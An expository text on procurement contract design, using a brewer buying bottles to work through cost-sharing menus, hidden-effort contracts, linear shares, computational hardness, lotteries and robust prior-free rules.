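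Chu and Sappington also simulated bell-shaped priors. With these, Rogerson's pair secured as little as a quarter of the gain in the main simulations, and about 1 per cent in an extreme case with a very wide range of costs. The cost-sharing pair never secured less than 78 per cent. Chu and Sappington cite Preston McAfee's earlier proof that, under fairly general conditions, two well-chosen cost-sharing contracts secure at least half the gain that the best menu does.

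### When the buyer doesn't know how hard it is to save

The brewer needs more information for the cost-sharing pair than for Rogerson's, because the right fraction depends on how hard it is for the glassmaker to cut his cost. For innate costs uniform on [20,28], her best cost-sharing contract pays 15.11 plus a third of the realised cost. Offering it with reimbursement as the alternative saves her 1.19 on average.

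Suppose the brewer is wrong about the glassmaker's trouble, and each pound he saves, up to 8, in fact takes trouble worth 0.7 pounds to him. He keeps only two thirds of each pound saved, so he makes no effort. Types with innate costs below 22.67 still take the contract, because it pays them more than their cost, and the brewer pays 0.30 more on average than if she had reimbursed everyone. A fixed price of 20 still saves her 0.36, and it can never cost her more than reimbursement, however much trouble the savings take, because no innate cost is below 20.

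Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, studies a buyer who has a prior over the supplier's innate cost but can't put probabilities on how much the supplier dislikes effort. She therefore judges each menu by the highest expected payment it could lead to. Garrett proves that a menu offering a choice between a fixed price and cost reimbursement makes that highest payment as low as possible. Other menus sometimes do equally well by this standard, but none has an expected payment that is never higher and sometimes lower.

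An outsider may lack information that the buyer has. British governments privatised utilities in the 1980s and regulated them in ways meant to reward savings, but the companies' profits later caused such resentment that the Blair government imposed a windfall tax. Garrett (2021), in *Payoff implications of incentive contracting*, considers an analyst who must predict whether the buyer will benefit from such a reform. The analyst knows the distribution of innate costs, perhaps from years of cost-plus contracts, but not how suppliers will respond to incentives. The buyer will know this when she designs the contract, and will choose the optimal one.

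If the prior is uniform, the buyer's expected gain is at least as large as the supplier's expected rent, so she gets at least half of the total efficiency gain. Her net gain from a type is what she gains from it minus the rent that its effort forces her to leave to others. When θ rises by a pound, so does F/f, and this net gain falls by the marginal cost of the type's effort. The type's own rent falls at the same rate. At the highest cost the rent is zero, and the net gain can't be negative because she can always ask for no effort. Her net gain is therefore at least as large as the rent for every type. For the engraved bottles, the net gain and the rent both average 1.33, so the split is even.

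The buyer's guaranteed gain depends on the prior. In one of Garrett's examples, innate costs lie between 1 and 2 and low costs are more likely. If the supplier expects a rent of 0.167, the buyer gains at least 0.224. In another example, the range is the same but most of the probability is near 2, and an expected rent of 0.044 guarantees the buyer a gain of only 0.011. Garrett adds that empirical studies tend to find many firms with low costs and a long tail with high ones, which is the more favourable case for the buyer.

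### When a few options are exactly optimal

The short menus in the results so far all lose at least a little, but a short menu loses nothing under certain conditions on how the surplus varies with quantity. Sandmann (2023) shows in *When Are Single-Contract Menus Profit-Maximizing?* that a seller should offer a single contract if the surplus function is more concave for higher types, the buyers who value the product most. If it is more convex for them, she should separate the types by offering them different contracts. The brewer should separate too, because her surplus from a low-cost glassmaker keeps growing with the order after her surplus from a high-cost one has peaked.

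Krähmer (2025), in *Optimal monopoly regulation with flexible investments*, finds a different reason, based on where the firm's cost comes from. The regulator first commits to a menu. The firm then invests to lower its production cost, and it can choose any probability distribution of costs, at a price that depends on the distribution. Only the firm sees the distribution and the resulting cost. After learning its cost, it picks from the menu or leaves without paying anything more. The regulator's prior over costs therefore depends on the menu it offers.

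Suppose that radical gambles are cheaper for the glassmaker than safe, gradual improvements. Under any menu, his profit is a convex function of his cost, because lower-cost types deliver more and so gain more from each further reduction. The marginal price of making a given cost more likely is then a concave function of that cost. Profit minus this marginal price is therefore convex and largest at one end of the range, so he puts all the probability on the lowest and highest possible costs. The regulator then faces only two types, so two options are enough. Krähmer interprets such a menu as a fixed-price-award-fee contract, common in defence procurement, in which the supplier gets a base fee for a standard delivery and an additional fee for a larger one.

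A single fixed price is enough if production at the highest cost isn't worthwhile. Suppose the glassmaker's old process costs 10 per truckload, at which the brewer wants no bottles, and a new process might bring the cost down to 2. Pursuing the new process with a probability f of success costs him 16f². The brewer offers a fixed price for eight truckloads that leaves him a profit of R if he succeeds, and he chooses f to maximise fR − 16f², which gives f = R/32. She earns 32 − R if he succeeds and nothing otherwise, so she sets R = 16 and offers 32 for the eight truckloads. He succeeds half the time, and she expects to earn 8, the most that any menu could bring her.

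The result is still inefficient, since a success is worth 32 and the efficient choice would be f = 1. Krähmer attributes this loss to the rising marginal cost of investment. When the firm's investment cost is linear in the probabilities, its marginal cost is constant, so it invests without earning a profit on the earlier units. The regulator then gets the full efficient surplus, even though it observes neither the investment nor the cost.

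When safe improvements cost less than gambles, the principal could lead the firm to choose any distribution, and longer menus can also work. A short menu may still be optimal. If the investment cost depends on the distribution only through K summary figures, such as its mean, some optimal menu has at most K + 1 options.

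## When the agent's effort is hidden as well

The brewer who bought engraved bottles could audit the final cost, which depended only on the glassmaker's type and effort. Many principals see only a result that also depends on luck. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) studies an agent whose type and effort are both hidden. In its example, a brand pays an influencer to post about its products without knowing how hard he works on a post or what the work costs him.

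### Paying for results

The agent chooses one of a finite number of actions. Action i takes γᵢ units of effort, and each unit costs him θ, so the action costs him θγᵢ. It produces each possible outcome with some probability and brings the principal an expected reward of Rᵢ, which is higher for actions that take more effort. Both parties know the efforts, probabilities and rewards, but only the agent knows θ and which action he takes. The principal bases her payment on the outcome she sees. She can tell when he has done nothing, because that leads to an outcome no other action produces.

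Payments to the agent can never be negative, a rule that economists call limited liability. Without it, a principal who knew θ could let a risk-neutral agent keep the whole reward in return for a fixed fee, and the agent would choose the efficient action. Limited liability rules this out because the principal can't charge the agent a fee.

Suppose the brewer hires a salesman to win an order from a hotel chain. He can spend zero, one or two weeks on it. If he works for one week, the chain places a large order (worth 12 to her) with probability 0.4, and otherwise a small one (worth 2). If he works for two weeks, the probability of a large order is 0.8. Her expected reward from zero, one or two weeks of work is therefore 0, 6 or 10. Each week of work costs him θ, and her prior on θ is uniform on [0,10].

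It is efficient for him to work two weeks if θ is below 4, one week if it is between 4 and 6, and not at all if it is higher. The efficient surplus averages 2.6. If she knew θ, she could get all of it by paying him 2.5θ for a large order and nothing for a small one. Each week of work would then raise his expected pay by θ, which equals his cost, so he would be willing to work for as long as she liked. Hidden effort alone therefore does not reduce her expected profit here.

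When she doesn't know θ and pays only for a large order, the best bonus is 6.25. A quarter of the types then work for two weeks, and she expects to earn 1.25. She does slightly better by paying half of the reward, 1 for a small order and 6 for a large one. The salesman then expects 3 for one week's work and 5 for two.

| Salesman's cost per week | Probability | Efficient number of weeks | Weeks he works for half the reward | Brewer's expected payoff from him |
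|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She earns 1.3 on average, half of the efficient surplus. He keeps 0.65, and the remaining 0.65 is never produced. The proportions were the same when the landlord and the sharecropper split the harvest evenly.

### Why half is the best share

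No contract can bring the brewer more than 1.3. The salesman's profit still falls with his cost at a rate equal to his effort, so the integration by parts used for bottles works here too. Her expected payoff is the average of Rᵢ minus the virtual cost times γᵢ, less any profit she leaves to the costliest type. With a uniform prior that starts at zero, the virtual cost is 2θ, so she would like each type to choose the action that maximises

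Rᵢ − 2θγᵢ

A salesman who keeps half of the reward maximises Rᵢ/2 − θγᵢ, which is half of the same expression. He therefore chooses the action she wants, whatever the actions and rewards are.

In their paper on linear contracts, Alon and colleagues prove this for any uniform prior that starts at zero and reaches costs so high that the principal wants no work from the costliest type. If her prior were uniform on [0,2], even the costliest type would be worth employing, and the brewer would earn more by paying a third of the reward (5.78) than by paying half (5).

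In this example, the brewer would do no better if she could watch the salesman and pay him by the week. She would post a price of 3 for the first week, which is worth 6 to her, and 2 for the second, which is worth 4. Paying him half of the reward gives him the same expected pay.

### Which plans the payments can produce

When only the agent's type is hidden, the principal can get any plan in which the quantity never rises with the cost. When only his effort is hidden, she can get him to take an action unless some mixture of his other actions would give each outcome the same probability as that action does, at a lower average cost. Any contract would pay the same on average for the mixture as for the action, so he would prefer at least one action in the mixture. Dütting and colleagues credit this result to Hermalin and Katz.

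When the agent's cost and effort are both hidden, he can misstate his cost and also change his action. Myerson showed in 1982 that the revelation principle still holds, so the principal can ask the agent for his cost and then give him a contract and a recommended action. She needs a menu under which no agent, whatever his cost, gains by lying, by ignoring the recommendation, or by doing both.

Alon and colleagues show that such a menu exists exactly when the types can't lower their total cost through a joint deviation that the principal can't detect. In such a deviation, each type chooses at random which type to claim and which action to take, but the agents who claim a given type still produce the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as that type would by following the plan. The types' total pay therefore stays the same, so if their total cost falls, at least one of them gains and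 the plan fails. The converse, that some payments will support the plan if no such deviation lowers total cost, follows from the duality theory of linear programming.

Their example shows that a brand may be unable to get the effort it wants from each type, even if that effort never rises with cost. An influencer's cost per unit of effort is either 1 or 4. One unit of effort brings a small success, worth 10 to the brand, ten units bring a big one, worth 30, and three units bring either with equal probability. Suppose the brand wants three units from both types, at a total cost of 3 + 12 = 15. The low-cost type could instead put in ten units and the high-cost type one, at a total cost of 10 + 4 = 14. If each claimed either type with equal probability, the brand would still see small and big successes equally often under each contract. The two types' total expected pay would therefore be the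 same but their total cost lower, so at least one of them would gain by deviating, whatever the contracts pay.

An influencer with a cost of 4 will put in three units of effort instead of one only if a big success pays at least 16 more than a small one. Under the same contract, the lower-cost type would put in ten units. The brand could write the lower-cost type a separate contract with a smaller gap between the two payments, but both contracts would have to pay the same on average for three units, or both types would claim the better one. The lower-cost type would then gain at least 1 by claiming a cost of 4 and putting in ten units.

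The brand's best menu without lotteries has two contracts, one paying 14 for a big success and the other paying 4 for a small one. The cheaper type chooses the first and puts in ten units, the other type chooses the second and puts in one, and the brand earns 11 on average. If the brand could see the effort, it could pay the cheaper type only 13, which is enough to stop him from taking the other contract. But when effort is hidden, he would accept the 13, put in only three units and hope for a big success. Paying him 1 more removes that temptation and lowers the brand's expected payoff by 0.5.

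### When the virtual-cost rule fails

Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen left open whether payments can always produce the plan derived from the virtual cost. Alon and colleagues later showed that they can't. In their counterexample the top effort is 5.5 units instead of ten, the two successes are worth 100 and 300, and costs lie between 0 and 10, with 87 per cent of the probability below 1. The plan assigns 5.5 units to types below 1, three units to types between 1 and 4, one unit to types between 4 and 9, and none to types above 9.

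Effort falls with cost, as it should. But a type with a cost of 4 per unit will put in three units instead of one only if a big success pays at least 16 more than a small one. A type with a cost of 2 per unit could claim to be that type and put in 5.5 units instead of three. His expected pay would rise by at least 8 and his total cost by 5, so he would gain at least 3.

When the brewer bought bottles, each option fixed the quantity, so the profit from an option was a straight line in the glassmaker's cost. An option that pays for results lets each type choose its own effort, so the profit from that option curves upwards as the cost falls. At every cost, the planned profit must be at least as high as every such curve, which is a stricter requirement than with straight lines. Limited liability can also stop the principal from reducing the highest-cost type's profit to zero.

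The virtual cost still gives an upper limit on what the principal can earn. If she finds a contract that reaches it, as the brewer did with the salesman, no other contract can earn her more.

### How much a fixed share can lose

A linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the reward, can do badly when the principal knows the agent's cost. Suppose the cost is 1 per unit of effort and the agent can do any one of four jobs, each with its own visible result.

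| Reward | Units of effort | Share needed | Principal's payoff with that share | Principal's payoff with a fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 | 81% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 99% | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 996.3 | 99.9% | 1 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 9,995.4 | 99.99% | 1 | 4.6 |

The agent moves from the third job to the fourth only if his share of the extra 9,000 covers the extra cost of 8,999.1. He needs almost all of it, and the principal has to give him the same share of the first 1,000 as well. If she instead offers a fixed fee for the fourth job's result, she pays only his cost. Each further job of this kind would add 0.9 to what she can earn with a fee but nothing to what she can earn by giving him a share.

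Dütting and colleagues report that, with n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. The loss from using a linear contract is large only when there are many actions and both rewards and costs vary widely.

Uncertainty about the agent's cost limits this loss. Suppose the prior starts at zero and its density never rises, so that higher costs are never more likely than lower ones. Alon and colleagues prove that some linear contract then earns at least a quarter of the efficient surplus, however many actions there are. A share of one half is enough. An agent with cost θ who keeps half of the reward works as hard as would be efficient for an agent with cost 2θ. The principal keeps the other half, which is at least half of the efficient surplus S(2θ) from that costlier agent. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

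½ ∫ S(2θ) f(θ) dθ = ¼ ∫ S(x) f(x/2) dx ≥ ¼ ∫ S(x) f(x) dx

where x stands for 2θ. The last step uses the fact that the density at x/2 is at least as high as the density at x.

The same contract guarantees the principal at least half of the best payoff that any menu can achieve. With such a prior, F(θ)/f(θ) is at least θ, so the virtual cost is at least 2θ. The plan that maximises the virtual surplus therefore requires no more effort than the agent exerts when given a half share. No menu can earn the principal more than the expected reward from that plan. The half share produces an expected reward at least as large, and the principal keeps half of it.

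The argument fails when the lowest cost is above zero. If costs start at 2 and the agent keeps half of the reward, even the lowest-cost type works only as hard as would be efficient at a cost of 4. No type works as hard as would be efficient for costs between 2 and 4, and types in that range may account for most of the total surplus. Alon and colleagues therefore add a small-tail condition, which requires types above some cost to produce at least a given fraction of the expected efficient surplus. For example, if the density of costs never rises and types with more than three times the lowest cost produce at least two thirds of that surplus, a linear contract earns at least a ninth of it.

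The condition depends on the available actions as well as the prior. With the four jobs in the table, an agent is worth hiring only if his cost is below about 1.23. Under a uniform prior on [1,100], fewer than one type in 400 has a cost that low. Although this prior is wide, all the surplus comes from types with nearly the same cost, so the principal is in nearly the same position as if the cost were known, and a fixed share can again do badly.

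These fractions are worst-case guarantees. The salesman's contract earned half of the efficient surplus, though the theorem guarantees only a quarter. Alon and colleagues advise readers to compare guarantees across settings and not to take the constants literally. The comparison suggests that a commission is a reasonable contract if the agents worth hiring have widely different costs. If they all have nearly the same cost, and the larger jobs bring in little more than they cost, the principal should pay for specific results.

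### When better agents lower the payoff

The best contract has some awkward properties that a commission lacks. Dütting and colleagues point out that it may pay the agent less for a better result, and that small errors in the probabilities can change it greatly. Alon and colleagues add that the best menu may need at least (n − 1)/2 different contracts even when there are only two outcomes besides the outcome of doing nothing.

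They also find that the principal's best payoff can fall when the agents' costs fall. In their example, the agent can work lightly, moderately or hard. Light work takes no effort, has an expected reward of 0.25 and never produces a letter of interest from the customer. Moderate work takes half a unit of effort, has an expected reward of 1 and produces a letter half the time. Hard work takes an enormous amount of effort, has an expected reward of just over 1 and almost always produces a letter. The letter is worth nothing to the principal.

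If every agent has a cost of 1, the principal should pay 1 for the letter. The agent then works moderately and expects to receive 0.5, which covers his cost and leaves her with 0.5. If instead one agent in ten has a cost of zero, that agent works as hard as he can and collects almost 1, so she earns almost nothing from him. Her expected payoff falls to about 0.45. She could pay for the reward instead of the letter, but light work sometimes brings the reward too, so she would have to pay about 0.67 on average to get moderate work from an agent with a cost of 1.

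In Laffont and Martimort's model, where only costs are hidden, the principal always gains when the low cost becomes more likely. When effort is hidden too, the letter is a good test of effort only if no agent can produce it at low cost, so it stops being a good test once the new agents can.

### What a computer can find

If the principal knows the agent's type, she can calculate the best contract quickly. For each action, she solves a linear program to find the cheapest payments that make the agent choose it. She then picks the action that leaves her the most profit.

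With a list of possible types, the principal has to choose an action for each one. If the salesman had 20 possible costs, there would be about 3.5 billion ways to assign each cost no weeks of work, one week or two. She only needs to test the 231 plans in which a higher cost never means more work, and a linear program can test each one and find its cheapest payments. Alon and colleagues prove that this method is fast for any fixed number of actions. A principal who distinguishes only three or four levels of effort can therefore find her best menu on an ordinary computer. With ten levels and 20 types, she would have about ten million plans to test.

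The count grows very quickly with the number of actions, and researchers hoped to find a better method for types that differ only in a single number. In auction theory, problems with such types are usually much easier than problems with more complicated ones. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) gives a more complicated example, a health insurer whose customers may or may not have pre-existing conditions, which affect how likely each outcome is. Finding the best menu for types like these is hard even with few actions.

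Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design*, show that this hope is unfounded. They convert any problem with general types into one where the types differ only in their cost per unit of effort. If the original problem has K types and n actions, the new one has K + 1 types and Kn + 1 actions. Every type can take any action in the new problem, but the costs and probabilities change exponentially from type to type, so each type has little reason to take actions designed for others. A good menu for the new problem yields an almost equally good one for the original.

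So no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best menu's payoff, even under a regular prior, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. A practitioner whose problem has many types and actions shouldn't trust a claim that software achieves, say, half of the optimum for every input. But the proof uses costs that differ by enormous factors, so it doesn't show that realistic cases are hard.

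In the same paper, Castiglioni and colleagues measure how much a principal can lose by offering one contract instead of a menu. In some cases with n actions, the best menu earns at least n/24 times as much as the best single contract. The ratio is never more than n, because a single linear contract always earns at least 1/n of what the best menu earns.

In their construction, each type has a suitable job, which sometimes leaves a mark of its own, and a decoy job, which costs slightly more and can leave the marks of every type. With a menu, each type can choose a contract that pays only for its own mark, so the decoys bring no extra pay. A single contract would have to pay for many marks, and the agents would switch to the decoys. By contrast, the brewer, who could count the bottles, lost only a ninth of her payoff by offering a single quantity.

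A single contract is enough if the principal can charge the agent for bad results and no action's outcome probabilities are a weighted sum of the other actions', even with negative weights. The principal can then choose payments that give each action any expected pay she likes, so one contract works like a price list for effort. The salesman's three actions meet the second condition, but the influencer's don't, because the outcome probabilities for three units of effort are the average of those for one unit and ten.

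### Errors in money instead of fractions

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2025), in *Single-dimensional Contract Design*, look for a contract whose payoff is within a fixed amount of money, ε, of the best single contract's. Such a contract is easier to find when types differ only in cost than when they are general. This is compatible with the hardness of guaranteeing a fraction of the best payoff, because the hard cases for that goal have tiny payoffs. A principal who offers nothing in such a case loses almost all of the possible payoff, but that is very little money.

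Their method uses the fact that agents with similar costs behave similarly. It divides the costs into bands of width δ, replaces each band with one representative type and finds the best contract for these types. An agent whose cost differs slightly from the representative's may then prefer a slightly different action, which could be much worse for the principal. To prevent this, the method gives the agent a small extra share, α, of whatever the principal would have kept from each outcome, so that he shares any loss his switch would cause her.

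If costs and rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the total loss is at most 2(δ/α + α), which is 4√δ when α = √δ. For any fixed ε, the number of bands doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so the running time is polynomial in the number of actions.

To come within 0.1 of the best payoff, the formula calls for 1,600 bands, so the time needed to solve the short list can grow like n¹⁶⁰⁰. Bernasconi and colleagues also prove that, again unless P = NP, no method's running time can be polynomial in both the problem's size and 1/ε. A practitioner can still use the two steps with far fewer bands, grouping similar agents, solving the smaller problem and giving up a little of her own share. The guarantee is then too weak to be of much use, so she has to test the contract on the full range of costs.

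### Menus with lotteries

A principal can also offer lotteries over contracts. The agent reports his type, and the principal draws the agent's contract at random from a set that depends on the report. Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen show that she may gain by drawing the recommended action and the payments together, but not by drawing them separately.

In the influencer example, the best menu without lotteries gives the cheaper type 4 from his own contract, while he could earn only 3 by claiming a cost of 4. The brand can use this gap by offering a lottery to an agent who reports a cost of 4. With probability 6/7, he gets the old contract, which pays 4 for a small success. With probability 1/7, he gets a contract that pays 4 for a small success and 20 for a big one, and requires three units of effort. An agent whose cost is 4 breaks even under both contracts. The cheaper type could now earn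 3 with probability 6/7 and 10 with probability 1/7 by lying, an average of exactly 4, so he still tells the truth. The brand's expected payoff rises from 11 to about 11.14.

*The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) describes problems with T types in which the best menu with lotteries earns more than the best menu without them by a factor proportional to T. When each type can only work or not work, however, menus of random shares beat a single share by at most a constant factor.

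Lotteries also make the calculation easier. In *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022) give a fast method that comes as close as the principal likes to the best payoff with lotteries, even for general types. There may be no best menu, only a limit that better and better menus approach. They show that without lotteries, the problem with general types is hard even with a fixed number of actions and only four outcomes. It is easy if the number of types is fixed or there are only two outcomes, such as success and failure.

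For a lottery to work in practice, the agent would have to trust the principal to draw the contract honestly and care only about his average profit. Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues cite such doubts about whether lotteries are practical as one reason researchers have studied them less than single contracts and ordinary menus.

### A single level of effort

The problem is much easier when the agent can only work or not work. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) uses the fact that each contract then sets a threshold, with types below it working and types above it doing nothing. The principal only has to choose one number, as the brewer did when posting a single price.

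Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, obtain a similar result when the agent also has a private probability of success. The principal pays only for success, so the agent works if the payment is at least his cost divided by that probability. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be a type that succeeds half of the time at a cost of 1 or a type that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at a cost of 2. The first type needs a payment of 2 and the second needs 2.5. If success is worth 10 to the principal, a payment of 2.5 brings her 4.875 on average, compared with 5 if she knew the type.

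When several candidates compete for one task and each reports his type, the best mechanism resembles Myerson's auction. The principal calculates a virtual value for each candidate, irons it where necessary, and gives the task to the candidate with the highest value, or to nobody if no value is positive. A computer can do this quickly, and the principal gains nothing from using lotteries.

With N candidates and K types for each, the principal can earn at least 1/(NK) of what she could earn if she saw the types but not the effort, simply by choosing one candidate and one payment in advance. In the worst cases, no mechanism earns her more than a constant multiple of that amount.

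The simplicity ends when there are several tasks to assign, because a type with a low cost for one task may have a high cost for another. Bollini and colleagues give an example with two agents and two tasks in which no best mechanism exists, because the principal can always earn slightly more by making certain assignments rarer and raising the payment for success in them. They also provide a fast method, for a fixed number of agents, that comes as close as she likes to the upper limit on her earnings.

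## When the prior may be wrong or must be learned

Each menu so far was the best one for a prior the principal trusted. Suppose the brewer posts her best menu for costs uniform on [2,6], but every furnace in the region is old and costs are really uniform on [4,6]. Nobody delivers more than four truckloads, and she earns 6.67 on average. With the right prior, she would have earned 8.67.

She can also underestimate how high costs may be. If she believes costs are uniform on [2,4], she posts the menu for that range and expects 18.67. If costs are actually uniform on [2,6], half of the possible glassmakers refuse, and she gets 9.33 on average.

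| Range the menu is built for | Payoff if costs are really 2 to 4 | Payoff if they are really 4 to 6 | Payoff if they are really 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 18.67 | 0 | 9.33 |
| 4 to 6 | 10 | 8.67 | 9.33 |
| 2 to 6 | 14.67 | 6.67 | 10.67 |

If the brewer underestimates costs, some glassmakers refuse and she gets nothing from them. If she overestimates costs, the glassmakers accept, but she pays them more than she needs to. For example, the largest order on the menu for costs between 4 and 6 is six truckloads for 32, and every glassmaker with a cost below 4 takes it.

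A brewer who is confident about the cost can lose the most from a small error. If she is sure that the cost lies between 3.9 and 4.1, she pays about 4.1 per truckload and expects to get 17.41. But a glassmaker whose cost is 4.2 refuses, and the brewer gets nothing. *Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) cites Madarász and Prat's finding that small errors in a seller's model can lead to large losses.

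Misjudging the probabilities does less harm than misjudging the range. The principal's best menu for costs between 2 and 6 gives her a payoff between 0 and 16, whatever the cost turns out to be. So if she misplaces 5 per cent of the probability, her estimate of the expected payoff from that menu is off by at most 0.8.

### A prior that nobody can check

A regulator may also misstate his prior on purpose, as critics of Bayesian regulation warn. Suppose he gives the firm's profit no weight, the firm's cost is 4, and he applies Baron and Myerson's policy to whatever prior he states.

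| Prior the regulator states | Truckloads sold | Consumers' gain | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [2,4] | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Uniform on [2,6] | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Uniform on [4,6] | 6 | 10 | 8 |

A cost of 4 is possible under all three priors, so the principal can favour consumers or the firm and defend the result as his honest opinion. The firm gains from persuading him that costs in its industry are high.

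One defence of the Bayesian approach is that no workable policy gives both consumers and the firm more than Baron and Myerson's at every possible cost, as Saglam (2016) proves in *On the Pareto Efficiency of a Socially Optimal Mechanism for Monopoly Regulation*. Such a policy would also give a higher expected payoff under the regulator's prior, but Baron and Myerson's already gives the highest.

This defence covers any prior that puts some probability on every possible cost, so a regulator who misstates his beliefs can use it too. Saglam also shows that countless other policies are no worse than Baron and Myerson's in this sense. In the bottle example, the regulator could pay the firm V(q) − 8 for any quantity q, so consumers would always gain 8. Compared with the best policy for the uniform prior on [2,6], the firm would earn more at every cost below 6, and consumers would gain more whenever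 the cost was above 4.83.

### Guaranteeing a share of the surplus

A buyer without a prior can do what Hurwicz and Shapiro's landlord did and choose the payment rule that guarantees her the largest fraction of the efficient surplus. *Procurement without Priors* finds this rule for a buyer who values q units at q^σ/σ, where σ lies between 0 and 1. Her demand responds more strongly to price when σ is higher.

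The rule pays the supplier a fixed share z of her value. Suppose each unit costs him c. He maximises zq^σ/σ − cq, so he produces until zq^(σ−1) = c, which gives

q = (z/c)^(1/(1−σ))

The buyer keeps the remaining share of the value:

(1 − z)/σ × (z/c)^(σ/(1−σ))

At the efficient quantity, which is the same formula with z = 1, the surplus is

(1 − σ)/σ × (1/c)^(σ/(1−σ))

Dividing the buyer's payoff by this surplus gives the fraction she gets:

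(1 − z)z^(σ/(1−σ))/(1 − σ)

The fraction does not depend on the supplier's cost, so the same share is best whatever that cost is. The fraction is largest at z = σ, where it equals σ^(σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 1/2 the buyer's problem is the same as the landlord's, and the even split guarantees the buyer half of the efficient surplus. As σ approaches 1, the guaranteed fraction falls to 1/e, or about 37 per cent. *Procurement without Priors* shows that the buyer's surplus and the supplier's profit together are always at least 2/e of the efficient surplus.

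No other payment rule guarantees the buyer more. Suppose that under some other rule the supplier's share of the value falls over some range of orders, and take a supplier who stops in that range. An extra unit earns him less than it would under a constant share of the same size, so he delivers less. The buyer keeps the same fraction of a smaller value, which leaves her below the guarantee. If the share never falls, it must level off at very small or very large orders, and there the rule does no better than a constant share.

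The rule is also close to the best menu for a particular prior. Suppose the probability that the cost is at most c is (c/C)^a, where C is the highest possible cost. The best menu then pays the share a/(1 + a) of the buyer's value, minus a constant. As a falls towards σ/(1 − σ) and C grows, the share approaches σ and the constant disappears. At σ = 1/2, the limiting prior is uniform from zero to a very high cost, so a buyer who pays half of her value acts much as if she held that prior.

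The guarantee is weaker if the supplier's cost per unit can rise with the size of the order. In the worst case, the first units cost him nothing and further units have a constant cost. He would have delivered those first units for very little, but the buyer pays the full share for them. At σ = 1/2, the best share and the guaranteed fraction are then both about 41 per cent. As σ approaches 1, the guaranteed fraction falls to zero.

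The brewer can use the same criterion, but she needs a different schedule because her value, 10q − q²/2, is not a power of q. If she paid 60 per cent of that value, a glassmaker with a cost above 6 would deliver nothing, although trade creates a gain at any cost below 10. If she instead pays 10q − q², a glassmaker with cost θ delivers (10 − θ)/2 truckloads, and she keeps a quarter of the efficient surplus at every cost below 10. If she is sure that the cost lies between 2 and 6, another schedule secures her about 55 per cent of the efficient surplus at every cost in that range.

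### Limiting the worst regret

Guo and Shmaya measure a policy by its regret, the amount by which the regulator's payoff falls short of what he would get with complete information. They look for the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Their regulator knows v, the most any consumer would pay for a unit, but not the firm's demand or cost.

If the regulator gives the firm's profit no weight, the best policy is a price cap at v/2. Suppose he sets the cap at k, and every consumer would pay v. If production is free, the firm charges k, and the regulator's regret is k per consumer. If the firm instead has a fixed cost equal to its revenue at the cap, it may close, and he loses the v − k per consumer that trade would have created. Lowering the cap reduces the first loss but increases the second, and the two are equal at v/2.

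When he gives profit a weight α, the first loss counts only as (1 − α)k, so he raises the cap to v/(2 − α). He also subsidizes each unit the firm sells below the cap, to give it a reason to serve consumers who can't pay much. Too large a subsidy could lead the firm to produce units worth less than they cost, so he limits the total subsidy.

A regulator who knew only that nobody would pay more than 10 for a truckload of bottles would cap the price at 5. If costs are uniform on [2,6], consumers gain 9.38 on average, compared with 9.48 under the best cap for that prior. But if the cost were just above 5, the firm would shut down, although trade would have created a surplus of 12.5.

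The brewer knows her own value for bottles, so she can apply the criterion with a full menu. Under the best menu for her uniform prior, her regret is largest at a cost of 2, where it equals the cheapest type's rent of 16. To lower it, she orders less from types with somewhat higher costs, which reduces the cheapest type's rent but raises her regret on the others. She does this until her regret is about 9.55 at every cost from 2 to 5.63. She buys nothing from types above 5.63, and no other menu has a smaller largest regret.

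### Using the prior second

Mishra and colleagues study a designer who has a prior but needs the approval of an authority that doesn't trust it, such as a supervisor or a regulator. She first finds all the menus with the highest guaranteed payoff, then picks from these the one with the highest expected payoff under her prior. A designer who doubts her own prior can follow the same two steps.

For the brewer, the highest payoff that any menu can guarantee is 8, the efficient surplus at a cost of 6. A menu offering 24 for four truckloads guarantees this payoff, as do many others. When the authority doubts only the distribution of costs and the prior is regular, Mishra and colleagues prove that the best menu on the shortlist is the usual one, except that no order falls below the efficient quantity for the costliest type, here four truckloads.

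Types with costs above 4 therefore deliver four truckloads for 24. Cheaper types deliver what they did before, but the brewer pays them 4 more, because they could otherwise earn more from the four-truckload order. She gets 8 from each of the higher-cost types and up to 12 from the cheaper ones.

| Cost per truckload | Payoff if she knows the cost | Best menu for the uniform prior | Highest guaranteed share | Smallest worst regret | Floor of four truckloads |
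|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 17.6 | 22.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 15 | 13.5 | 15 | 11 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7 | 6.9 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 8 |
| Average under the uniform prior | 18.67 | 10.67 | 10.27 | 9.19 | 9.33 |

If her prior is right, the brewer gives up 0.40 to guarantee a share, 1.48 to limit her regret and 1.33 to secure the worst case. The regret rule protects her against missing a large gain from a cheap supplier, but she earns little or nothing from costly ones. The worst-case rule protects her against costly suppliers but gives up some of the gain from cheap ones. It would earn her 8 if costs were really uniform on [4,6], more than the 6.67 from her original menu, but only 10.67 instead of 14.67 if they were uniform on [2,4].

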